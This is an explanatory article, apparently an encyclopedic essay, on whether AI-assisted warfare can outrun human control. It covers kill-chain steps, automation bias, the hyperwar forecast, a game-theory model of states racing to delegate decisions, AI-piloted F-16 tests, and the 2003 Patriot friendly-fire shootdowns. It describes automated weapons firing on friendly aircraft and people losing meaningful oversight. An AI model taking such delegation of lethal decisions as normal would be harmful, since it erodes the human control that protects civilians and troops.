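# Machine-speed combat: whether wars fought with AI can outrun human control, and what states are doing about it

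## What it means for combat to outrun human control

Machine-speed combat is fighting in which machines sense, decide or act faster than people can review what they do. A limited form dates to the 1980s, when the United States fielded two air-defence systems, Patriot on land and Aegis at sea, that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator had switched that mode on (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Newer software does some of the work that used to occupy large staffs, such as reading surveillance imagery, proposing targets and pairing each target with a weapon. The concern is that as machines take over more of this work, wars could start, spread or kill people in ways that no one chose.

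Military writers usually explain the appeal of speed with the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of fighting as a repeating decision cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. A side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. People are often the slowest part of the cycle, so each side has a reason to give them less to do. Some authors expect this to end in "hyperwar" or a "battlefield singularity", two names for combat too fast for human thought to follow. Others fear a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate against one another before anyone can intervene.

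### One attack, step by step

"Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence from spotting a target to checking the damage. An American air strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003 shows its pace before modern AI. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) puts the supposed sighting of Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m., the order re-routing a B-1 bomber at 2:48 and the crater at no later than 3 p.m. People spent roughly 48 minutes of that hour passing on, weighing and approving information, and the flying and bombing took roughly 12. The fast strike could not make up for whatever was wrong with the initial report. Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him that December.

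The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides the chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

To *find* is to detect something that might be a target. The number of people available to look has long limited how much a military can find. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. Software that sorts imagery addresses this shortage.

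In the *fix* step, analysts point more sensors at the object to identify it and determine its exact location. An image classifier, a program trained to attach labels such as "tank" or "truck" to pictures, can propose the identification. *Tracking* means keeping sensors on the object, and if they lose it, the staff must repeat the fix step. Software can do most of the tracking with little help.

Most of the judgement happens in the step named *target*. Staff choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it, estimate the harm to nearby people and property, check the strike against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, and get approval. The doctrine warns that this can be the longest step and suggests running parts of it in parallel with the others. Decision-support software shortens it greatly. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on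 Iran* reports that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software of this kind, replaced eight or nine separate systems with one screen, on which a commander can click to pick a target and then a strike package.

In the *engage* step, the staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator. A weapon with its own sensors and software can take over this step, as well as the fixing and tracking. In the *assess* step, sensors record the result and the staff decide whether to strike again, so an error at this step carries over into the next attack. Software can compare images from before and after the strike.

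How long all this takes depends on when the staff learn of the target. Planned air strikes go through a cycle of roughly 72 to 96 hours, and the staff prepare several days' plans at once. For targets that turn up during the fighting, they may have only minutes. According to the Air Force doctrine, a compressed decision cycle leaves less time to coordinate, and the risks for commanders to weigh include hitting friendly troops, harming civilians and breaking the law of war. A staff working with telephones and paper maps instead of AI faces the same trade-off when it hurries.

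The staff must check international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, and three of its rules matter throughout. Distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so the quality of the information matters as much as the outcome. The rule of precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to cancel or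 suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. Verifying a target and cancelling an attack both take time and require a person or system that can notice a mistake.

### Too little time, too many decisions, too little understanding

People can fall behind machines in quite different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

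The most obvious way combat can outrun human control is by leaving people too little time to react. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and closer to half a second when there are several possible signals, each requiring a different response. A driver surprised by an obstacle commonly takes between one and one and a half seconds to brake. Unlike these reflexes, reading a display, asking a colleague and deciding whether a dot is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft takes many seconds at best, and often minutes.

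Missile defence shows how little time a crew can have to make a decision. The curve of the earth hides a missile flying 5 metres above the waves from a ship's radar 20 metres above the water until the missile is about 28 kilometres away. At just under the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about a minute and a half. At three times the speed of sound, it arrives in less than 30 seconds, and the defending missile needs part of that time to fly out. A crew can still press a button in half a minute, but it can hardly investigate anything.

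The volume of decisions can be a problem even when no single decision is urgent. In the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US forces hit 1,000 targets, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. This rate indicates how much reviewing capacity a force needs if it wants to examine every target carefully. It does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, since many officers work in parallel and staffs often prepare the first day's targets well in advance.

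AI can reduce the number of people who work on targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who write for a research centre at Georgetown University, report that a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people in 2022 for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The ratio is rough because the two operations were different. Most of the 1,980 people no longer needed were presumably moving data between spreadsheets and slides, which is slow and introduces errors, but some of them could also have noticed that a report looked wrong.

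Too little understanding is the hardest of these to see from outside. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a classic failure in which a classifier learns to recognise tanks from pictures taken in European or winter landscapes and is then used in a desert. They add that a classifier can report a wrong label with high confidence, and that tools to detect such failures automatically generally do not yet exist. An officer who sees "tank, 96 per cent" cannot tell from the number whether the picture resembles those the software was trained on. An extra hour helps only if the officer can use it to check other evidence, such as the original picture or a report from another source.

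These shortfalls make one another worse. A large number of proposals leaves less time to review each one, and a reviewer short of time relies on the software's own summary. An unnoticed failure does the most damage when the reviewer is relying on that summary.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" in the usual terms for the human role is this same decision cycle. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the machine attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out* of the loop, a person can neither approve nor stop attacks once the machine is running. Operators can switch the same weapon between these modes, so the labels describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself.

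The United States defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition expressly covers weapons with a human on the loop, meaning a person who supervises the weapon and can override it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the American categories depend on what the operator does, not on how advanced the technology is, so a fairly simple device can qualify as autonomous while a very sophisticated one can fall outside the definition.

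States have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, though the drafts have come close to the American one. The *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the United Nations expert group in Geneva (the GGE on LAWS), describes a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The American wording may change. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered an update, and Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about it.

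A decision-support system, by contrast, finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person, as Maven does. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define the military kind by six functions: it takes in many sorts of data, generates information tailored to each user, lets users build their own displays and reports, automates steps needed to carry out a decision, shares one picture among many users, and connects directly to existing systems. Such software can therefore both prepare a decision and help carry it out, for instance by writing and sending the message that assigns the target. The human decision may be a brief step in a process that is otherwise automatic.

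The outcome in that moment depends heavily on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Laziness plays only a small part. People who use a tool that is right most of the time come to see checking as wasted effort, and so don't check enough when it is wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a variant in which staff stop comparing sources because they assume the software has already done so. They add that the same software could, in principle, make double-checking easier, and they recommend better interfaces, training and certification as partial remedies.

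### Why pressing "approve" may not be control

A fair test of human control is whether the person would have stopped a bad proposal. In a hypothetical case, an officer must approve every strike that a decision-support system proposes, and a proposal arrives every 90 seconds. The screen shows a location, a label and a confidence score, but the imagery behind the label is in another system. The officer can approve a strike with a click but must write a reason to refuse one. This officer is in the loop by any definition, and investigators could easily find the name on each approval, but nearly all the same strikes would go ahead if a timer pressed the button instead.

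Passing that test takes at least four things. The officer needs enough time to examine the case rather than just react to it. The officer also needs information from outside the machine's own summary, including what the summary leaves out. Third, the officer must understand what the system is good at, how it fails, and whether today's conditions resemble those it was built for. Finally, the officer needs the power to refuse or stop, without which time and information are no help. That power requires a working control, a weapon that can still be called back, and superiors who do not punish hesitation.

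The academic literature on "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in a 2013 report, proposes similar conditions. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) calls for human understanding, the ability to change the outcome by intervening, and responsibility that can be traced to a person. It concedes that "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition. Traceable responsibility is the easiest of these conditions to satisfy on paper, as the example of the officer with the queue shows.

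People also have to keep up their understanding of a system after it enters service, because conditions and software both change. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed ten officials building AI projects for the Pentagon. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects are a tiny sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

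Human control does not necessarily require a person to trigger each attack. American policy has never been based on such a requirement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the policy did not contain the phrase "human in the loop". The U.S. Department of Defense asks for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise some of that judgement in advance, for example by switching on a ship's missile defences for one hour, in open water, against fast incoming objects only. The Geneva group's 2023 report took the same approach, calling on states to limit the types of targets, the duration and the scope of such weapons' operations and to train the operators, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal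 autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Commenting on the group's final report in 2026, Turkey said that it does not interpret "control" as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript.

Setting limits in advance eases the shortage of time, because the commander thinks before the missile appears. But it requires more understanding, because the commander has to foresee what the weapon may encounter. That is fairly easy in empty ocean but much harder over a city, where a bus can turn into the street after the weapon is on its way.

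## The forecast of hyperwar and the case against it

The word "hyperwar" took on its present meaning in 2017, when John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition, published the article "On Hyperwar". In a later book, they define hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision-making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that a side can respond almost instantly. The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* quotes nearly the same words from the original article.

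People would still give broad instructions, but machines would plan, carry out and adjust the operation, making thousands of smaller decisions without human approval. Husain and Allen expect that a force would never run short of commanders, because software is easy to copy. They also expect machines to gather scattered drones at one point, strike, and disperse them before the enemy could send help, which would let a small force beat a larger one. Supply would be simpler too, because a robot needs only energy and ammunition, and no medical team has to rescue a damaged one.

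Elsewhere the two men predict less than their definition suggests. Husain, whose company worked on AI for air combat and so had a commercial interest in the subject, told C4ISRNET in 2017 that the choice to start hostilities rests with people, and that pulling the trigger might still require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in small conflicts. By December 2021 Allen was using "hyperwar" for any acceleration of conflict through advancing technology, according to a talk summary from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University. That definition is broad enough to include the acceleration brought by railways and radio.

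Some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) reached a similar idea separately. According to Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), they anticipated a point at which the human mind could no longer keep up with combat. Commanders would then move from *in* the loop to *on* it, keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. Kania found no official PLA strategy for military AI and thought a consensus on removing people from the loop unlikely. She traces much of the enthusiasm to the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which influential PLA strategists took as proof that machines could do the kind of planning commanders do. Unlike commanders in war, however, Go players can see the whole board and take turns.

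Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, later gave a more cautious version of the forecast on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He starts from automated missile defence, a small area where machines already fight at their own speed, and imagines it growing over several decades until swarms of thousands of drones face each other along a whole front. People would be like a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general plan but can't step into the play. Husain wants the United States to get there first, whereas Scharre sees this future as a danger and thinks militaries still have choices about how they use the technology.

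### The argument in four premises

The three versions share an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. In war, the side that decides faster tends to win.
2. Machines can complete the decision cycle faster than people can.
3. States will therefore delegate decisions to machines, each partly out of fear that its rivals will.
4. Past some point, people can neither approve what the machines do nor follow it.

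A reader can accept some of these and doubt others. For example, the case for machine speed in missile defence depends only on the first two, and they have to hold only during a very short engagement.

### Where speed decides the outcome

Boyd's theory gives the first premise less support than many who cite the theory assume. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that the popular version, which draws the loop as four boxes in a circle, leaves out most of what Boyd meant. Boyd emphasized orientation, the picture of the situation that a commander forms from experience, culture and new information. This picture affects what the commander looks for and which choices seem open. If it is wrong, as perhaps it was in the 2003 Baghdad strike, a side that speeds up only acts on its mistake sooner.

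Boyd also wrote that the cycle takes longer at higher levels of an organisation, and that the fast rhythm of the lower levels must fit inside the slower rhythm above them for the whole to stay coherent. A squadron may fight in seconds, but it serves a campaign that a headquarters plans over days. Johnson reports that other critics think the loop has little to offer outside air-to-air combat. Boyd's defenders and these critics disagree about the theory's worth, but neither reading makes speed the key to winning wars in general.

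Travel time also limits the value of quick decisions. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes about 67 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres. If a staff takes ten minutes to approve the launch, software that approves it instantly cuts the total from 77 minutes to 67, about an eighth less. A ship steaming at 20 knots from San Diego to Taiwan takes about twelve days, and software can't shorten that by much. Quick decisions matter far more to a ship's crew with 30 seconds before a missile hits, because deciding can use up nearly all of that time.

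Husain and Allen partly answer this objection by pointing out that drones lying dormant near the front use almost no resources and can assemble in minutes, so less of the total time is spent on travel. This works only for forces already in place. Trucks and ships still have to bring the drones there, along with spare parts and the people who repair them.

Politics can slow a war down even when one side wins every battle. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay argues that war settles disputes partly by revealing how much each side is willing to suffer, which fighting with robots does not reveal. An opponent who keeps losing to machines may avoid them, attack civilians, spread the fighting to places without robots or prolong the war. Lindsay therefore expects quick tactical victories to produce longer conflicts with more civilian suffering. He acknowledges that this is speculation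 but sees signs of it in the American drone campaigns. Scharre also thinks people will probably have to suffer and die before wars end, however good the machines become.

The first premise therefore holds best when the decision takes up most of the time available and the two sides' machines are already within reach of each other, as in missile defence and close air combat.

### What AI pilots have done so far

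Air combat has also provided the most public tests of the second premise. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest called AlphaDogfight. In the final event, a program built by the company Heron Systems fought a human F-16 pilot in a simulator. The program won 5–0 by most accounts, though Husain's *AI is Shaping the Future of War* gives the score as 5–1. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can do. Husain acknowledges that people questioned the fairness of the rules, and Johnson groups the contest with video games, which also have fixed parameters and a controlled setting.

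DARPA and the Air Force then moved to real aircraft, mainly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In 2023 it flew AI-controlled dogfights within visual range against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. Officials did not say publicly which side won. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the following May the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, rode in an AI-controlled F-16 that pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. The flight showed that officials trusted the system enough to put the secretary aboard, but a single demonstration does not measure combat skill.

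Such tests were limited because the aircraft usually worked from simulated sensor data. Real data are noisy and incomplete, and New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers like to isolate one problem at a time. In April 2026 the test team fitted the X-62A with an infrared sensor that tracks an aircraft by its heat, and an AI agent used the sensor's live data to steer towards a crewed T-38 jet. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the agent flew 27 intercepts in eight flights.

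This answers part of Johnson's objection, since the agent handled real data outside a simulator, but its task was narrow. Lockheed Martin, which made the sensor and the agent, describes the task in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) as flying the jet into position for an intercept. That does not include determining whether an unknown aircraft is hostile or deciding whether to shoot. The company gives no count of failed attempts and no comparison with a human pilot. A safety pilot sat in the cockpit on every flight.

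In July DARPA (2026) announced that AI had also begun flying F-16s from the ordinary fleet, after engineers added a kit that lets the pilot hand over or take back control with one switch. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, and fighting beyond visual range is the next step, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Long-range combat is much harder to test fairly because a pilot has to judge what a faint signal is and what its owner intends, which is most of what Boyd called orientation. DARPA's programme manager said in the announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform, and how far people could trust it, in a real war.

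### What automation depends on

Lindsay's main objection to the second premise is about the organisations that use AI. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Today's AI makes prediction easier, which means filling in missing information, such as the label for a picture. Judgement means deciding which outcomes are worth having. A weather program can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. As prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable, and Lindsay argues that businesses have both because laws, shared standards and stable markets supply them.

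War undermines the conditions AI needs to work well. Enemies hide, deceive and feed each other false data, and each war differs from the last, so there are few good examples to learn from. Allies and ministries disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay examines eight conditions that the researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell set out for successful machine learning, and finds most of them hard to meet in combat. One is that what the machine has learned should not change quickly, which would be harder to meet if AI made war faster.

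In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Reagan administration's planned missile shield, which needed software to manage a battle lasting 30 to 90 minutes. Parnas observed that military software normally becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field. During the Vietnam War, they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile battle would leave no time for such repairs, and nobody could rehearse it realistically beforehand.

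Lindsay argues that automation works best on tasks that an organisation has already made routine. He does not deny that armed forces already use automated weapons, but he therefore expects more from automation in logistics and administration than in combat. The staff work of targeting is partly routine, with fixed steps, forms and no-strike lists, so the spread of Maven fits his account fairly well, even though this work leads to air strikes.

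Lindsay gives stronger reasons to think that automated war would go badly than to think that states will refrain from it. Parnas recalled colleagues who knew that the missile-shield software could not work but still wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research. A military can buy a system that fails in the conditions Lindsay describes and not find out until it is at war.

Husain replies that doubters assume the future will resemble the past. He writes that nobody has yet built an AI able to fight alone for long, but that this does not show that nobody can. He is right about the logic, and the 2026 flights did remove one simplification of the earlier tests. But his conclusion, "In time, AI will win", has no date, so no result could refute it. Lindsay's quip that machine-speed war is ten years away and always will be has the same defect.

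Husain also says that most of the scenarios in the hyperwar book have come true, citing the drone attack on the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq. The attack is good evidence that drones let a weaker party strike from far away, but the two sides were not competing to make decisions faster, because the target was fixed and the attackers could choose when to attack.

### The speed race as a game

The third premise is about how states respond to what they see each other doing, and there is some evidence that they are watching. Kania describes PLA researchers who follow the Pentagon's AI plans closely and fear a "generational gap" between the two forces. Scharre quotes former US deputy defense secretary Bob Work, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster.

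Other evidence suggests that militaries may be reluctant to delegate decisions to machines. Scharre says that senior American officers strongly prefer to keep people in the loop, although official policy does not require it. The PLA tends to concentrate decisions at the top, and its senior commanders sometimes bypass the chain of command to direct small units themselves. Such commanders might refuse to delegate to a machine, or they might trust a machine more than they trust their junior officers. Kania leaves both possibilities open.

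A simple game shows what the outcome depends on. Two states each choose whether to keep people in the decision or delegate it to machines. If neither delegates, each scores 0. If only one delegates, it gains 4 points from its speed and its slower rival loses 8. Any state that delegates also loses 2 points to machine mistakes if its machines are fairly reliable, or 5 if they are not. If both delegate, neither is faster, and each loses 1 further point because the machines may react to one another in ways that nobody predicted. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The last column of the table halves the value of speed, as the sceptics would, so a state that delegates alone gains 2 points from its speed and its rival loses 4.

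| Score for one state | Reliable machines, speed matters greatly | Unreliable machines, speed matters greatly | Unreliable machines, speed matters half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither delegates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state delegates | +2 | −1 | −3 |
| Only the rival delegates | −8 | −8 | −4 |
| Both delegate | −3 | −6 | −6 |

If the machines are reliable, a state does better by delegating whatever its rival does. It gets +2 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −3 instead of −8 if the rival delegates. Both states therefore delegate and get −3 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

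If the machines are unreliable, a state that is sure its rival will hold back should do the same, since 0 beats −1, but one that is sure its rival will delegate should also delegate, since −6 beats −8. With these numbers, a state that is unsure should delegate if it thinks the chance of its rival delegating is above one in three. At an even chance, for example, holding back scores −4 on average and delegating scores −3.5. Two states that both want restraint can therefore end up in a race to delegate only because each suspects the other will.

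When speed matters half as much, each state is better off keeping people in the decision even if its rival does not. The slower state loses something, but less than it would lose from its own machines' mistakes. Lindsay and Johnson describe roughly this situation.

The value of verification, or checking what the other side is doing, differs in each case. It matters most when machines are unreliable and speed counts, because evidence that lowers the suspicion below one in three is enough by itself to make restraint the better choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival is holding back does not remove the temptation to cheat, so checking helps only if getting caught has consequences. If a cheat gains 2 for a year before the rival finds out and delegates too, a single year at −3 wipes out the gain. Inspectors would have to work quickly, and the cheat must not be able to win a war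 before they find out. In the sceptics' case, no verification is necessary.

Checking would be difficult. Husain argues that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is not a large object that is easy to detect, monitor or ban. An inspector who found the kit in one of DARPA's converted F-16s would learn that AI can fly the jet, but not whether it will be switched on in a war. The switch also offers some reassurance. A state that can change over in an hour loses less by waiting to see what its rival does, which makes the −8 loss smaller.

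If engineers make the machines more reliable, the two states move from the table's middle column to the left one, where restraint is hardest to sustain. The race then does less damage (−3 instead of −6), but trust alone can no longer prevent it.

For real states, the column that applies probably depends on the weapon. Missile defence at sea, which navies automated decades ago, resembles the left column. A planned strike on a bridge resembles the right column, because the bridge can still be hit a day later. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has argued that a state may value speed very highly if it fears for its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

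### What people would still be able to do

The fourth premise combines several losses of control that can happen separately. People might stop approving individual shots but still decide when and where weapons may fire, as they do with a ship's missile defences. The Chinese writers in Kania's account expected commanders to keep that authority. Husain expects them to keep the decision to start a war.

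A war fought at machine speed may be harder to stop than a market crash. Scharre notes that stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too wildly, but nobody can impose a pause on two armies. He is also unsure that a machine could follow the vague orders that matter most in a crisis. A soldier told to "defend yourself, but don't start a war" knows roughly what the government wants and can work out the rest on the spot, but an officer programming a swarm would have to decide beforehand what counts as defence.

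Johnson doubts that militaries could safely limit automation to small tactical decisions and leave strategy to people. Small decisions can have large consequences, and software also filters the information commanders see. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too readily, grows under stress and time pressure. A general could therefore keep full formal authority and still do little more than approve the software's account of the war.

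Lindsay expects people to become busier because they will have to repair the systems, find new data when the enemy changes tactics and settle arguments about what the machines should try to achieve. He leaves open whether they could do this work at the speed of the fighting. If they could not, an army might depend on human judgement more than ever but have less chance to use it.

Husain has never argued for removing people entirely. In the 2017 interview he said that reducing human control too far too soon would put safety and transparency at risk, but that keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to a faster enemy. He called for a precise balance but did not say how a commander would recognise it before a war.

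## Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and the limits of human supervision

In missile defence, armed forces have been looking for the balance Husain wants since the 1970s. The US Army's Safeguard system, designed to stop Soviet nuclear missiles, needed a person only to start it, and the computer would then fight the battle. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, thinks this was reasonable. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept very high risks.

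Patriot's engineers adapted Safeguard's logic for a battery that operates at much lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and targets are harder to identify. Patriot entered service in 1984 with two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Early studies suggested that the automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it handled clear cases well but ambiguous ones badly, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles and the engagements were too fast and complex for people to direct step by step.

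### The seconds available to a ship

A ship has the same problem when its radar first detects a low-flying missile about 28 kilometres away. That distance assumes the radar is at a height of 20 metres and the missile at 5 metres. It comes from a rule of thumb that a radar can detect objects out to roughly 4.12 × (√a + √b) kilometres, where a is the radar's height in metres and b is the missile's.

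The crew cannot spend the missile's whole approach deciding. Only the first row of the table follows from the geometry. The other rows are illustrative round numbers, based on a crew that wants to hit the missile at least 3 kilometres away, so that debris does not strike the ship, and an interceptor that takes 3 seconds to get going and then averages 1,000 metres a second.

| Seconds | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
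|---|---|---|
| From the radar horizon to the ship | 93 | 31 |
| Missile's last 3 km | −10 | −3 |
| Radar confirms the track | −5 | −5 |
| Interceptor launches and flies 3 km | −6 | −6 |
| Crew identifies the object | −10 | −10 |
| Left for the decision | 62 | 7 |

Seven seconds is too short to ask another ship what it sees. To leave time for a second shot, the crew has to fire the first one earlier. If it needs 5 seconds to find out whether the first interceptor missed, it still has 48 seconds to decide on the first shot against the slower missile. Against the faster one, it would have to launch about a second after the missile came over the horizon, before the radar had confirmed that anything was there.

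Better sensors can provide more time than faster decisions can. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile about 235 kilometres away. If the aircraft passed the data on at once, the ship would have 13 minutes' warning of the slower missile and more than four minutes' warning of the faster one.

### Three friendly-fire incidents

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. Their crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Two people in a van ran each battery's engagements. They saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review describes, rather than the aircraft themselves. The system also sent aircraft a coded radio query called IFF, for "identification friend or foe".

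At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its flight path fitted the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The Tornado's pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, died instantly.

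The IFF check had failed both in the aircraft and on the ground. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send the encrypted query but did not have the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had limited information about other aircraft in the area.

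Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. Neither specifies when its count begins, so they may be measuring different things. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

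In another incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American F-16. The pilot, who was in direct control of his weapon, made the same kind of mistake as the Patriot crews when he took the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the aircraft hit a radar, and the U.S. Army says that nobody was killed or hurt.

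The last incident, in early April, happened despite a safeguard added after the loss of the Tornado. Commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its seeker near the predicted intercept point, found a US Navy F/A-18 there and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

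An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair and based on hindsight. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The safeguard required a human action before each launch, but the director did not realise that this action was the order to fire.

### Rare errors in a crowded sky

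The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But the board also noted that these nine engagements took place among some 41,000 coalition flights.

With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a tiny error rate was dangerous. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. But US Patriot units made only 11 engagements in all, so 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft. Had Iraq fired 200 missiles and Patriot made the same two errors, the share would have been about 1 per cent. (One in 20,500 is only a rough guide to reliability, because some flights never came near a battery and others passed several.)

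To judge whether a missile symbol is correct, a crew needs to know how many friendly aircraft are nearby as well as how reliably the computer identifies missiles. The Ministry of Defence found that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and should have been much tighter, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. Air-defence systems did not share enough information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The board called for more operator involvement and control.

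### Why the crews trusted the system

Hawley traces the crews' trust in Patriot to decisions that others made years earlier. Tests had repeatedly shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not include warnings about it. After the 1991 war, the Army cut training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Units taught soldiers to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

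Hawley had warned of these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has a personal stake in the explanation, but the two official inquiries support much of it. The British inquiry also found that Patriot crews learned to trust the system and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can reliably do this. People are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and they lose the habit of doing the task themselves. When something goes wrong, they have to work out what is happening before they can respond. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

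### The *Vincennes*, where people made the error

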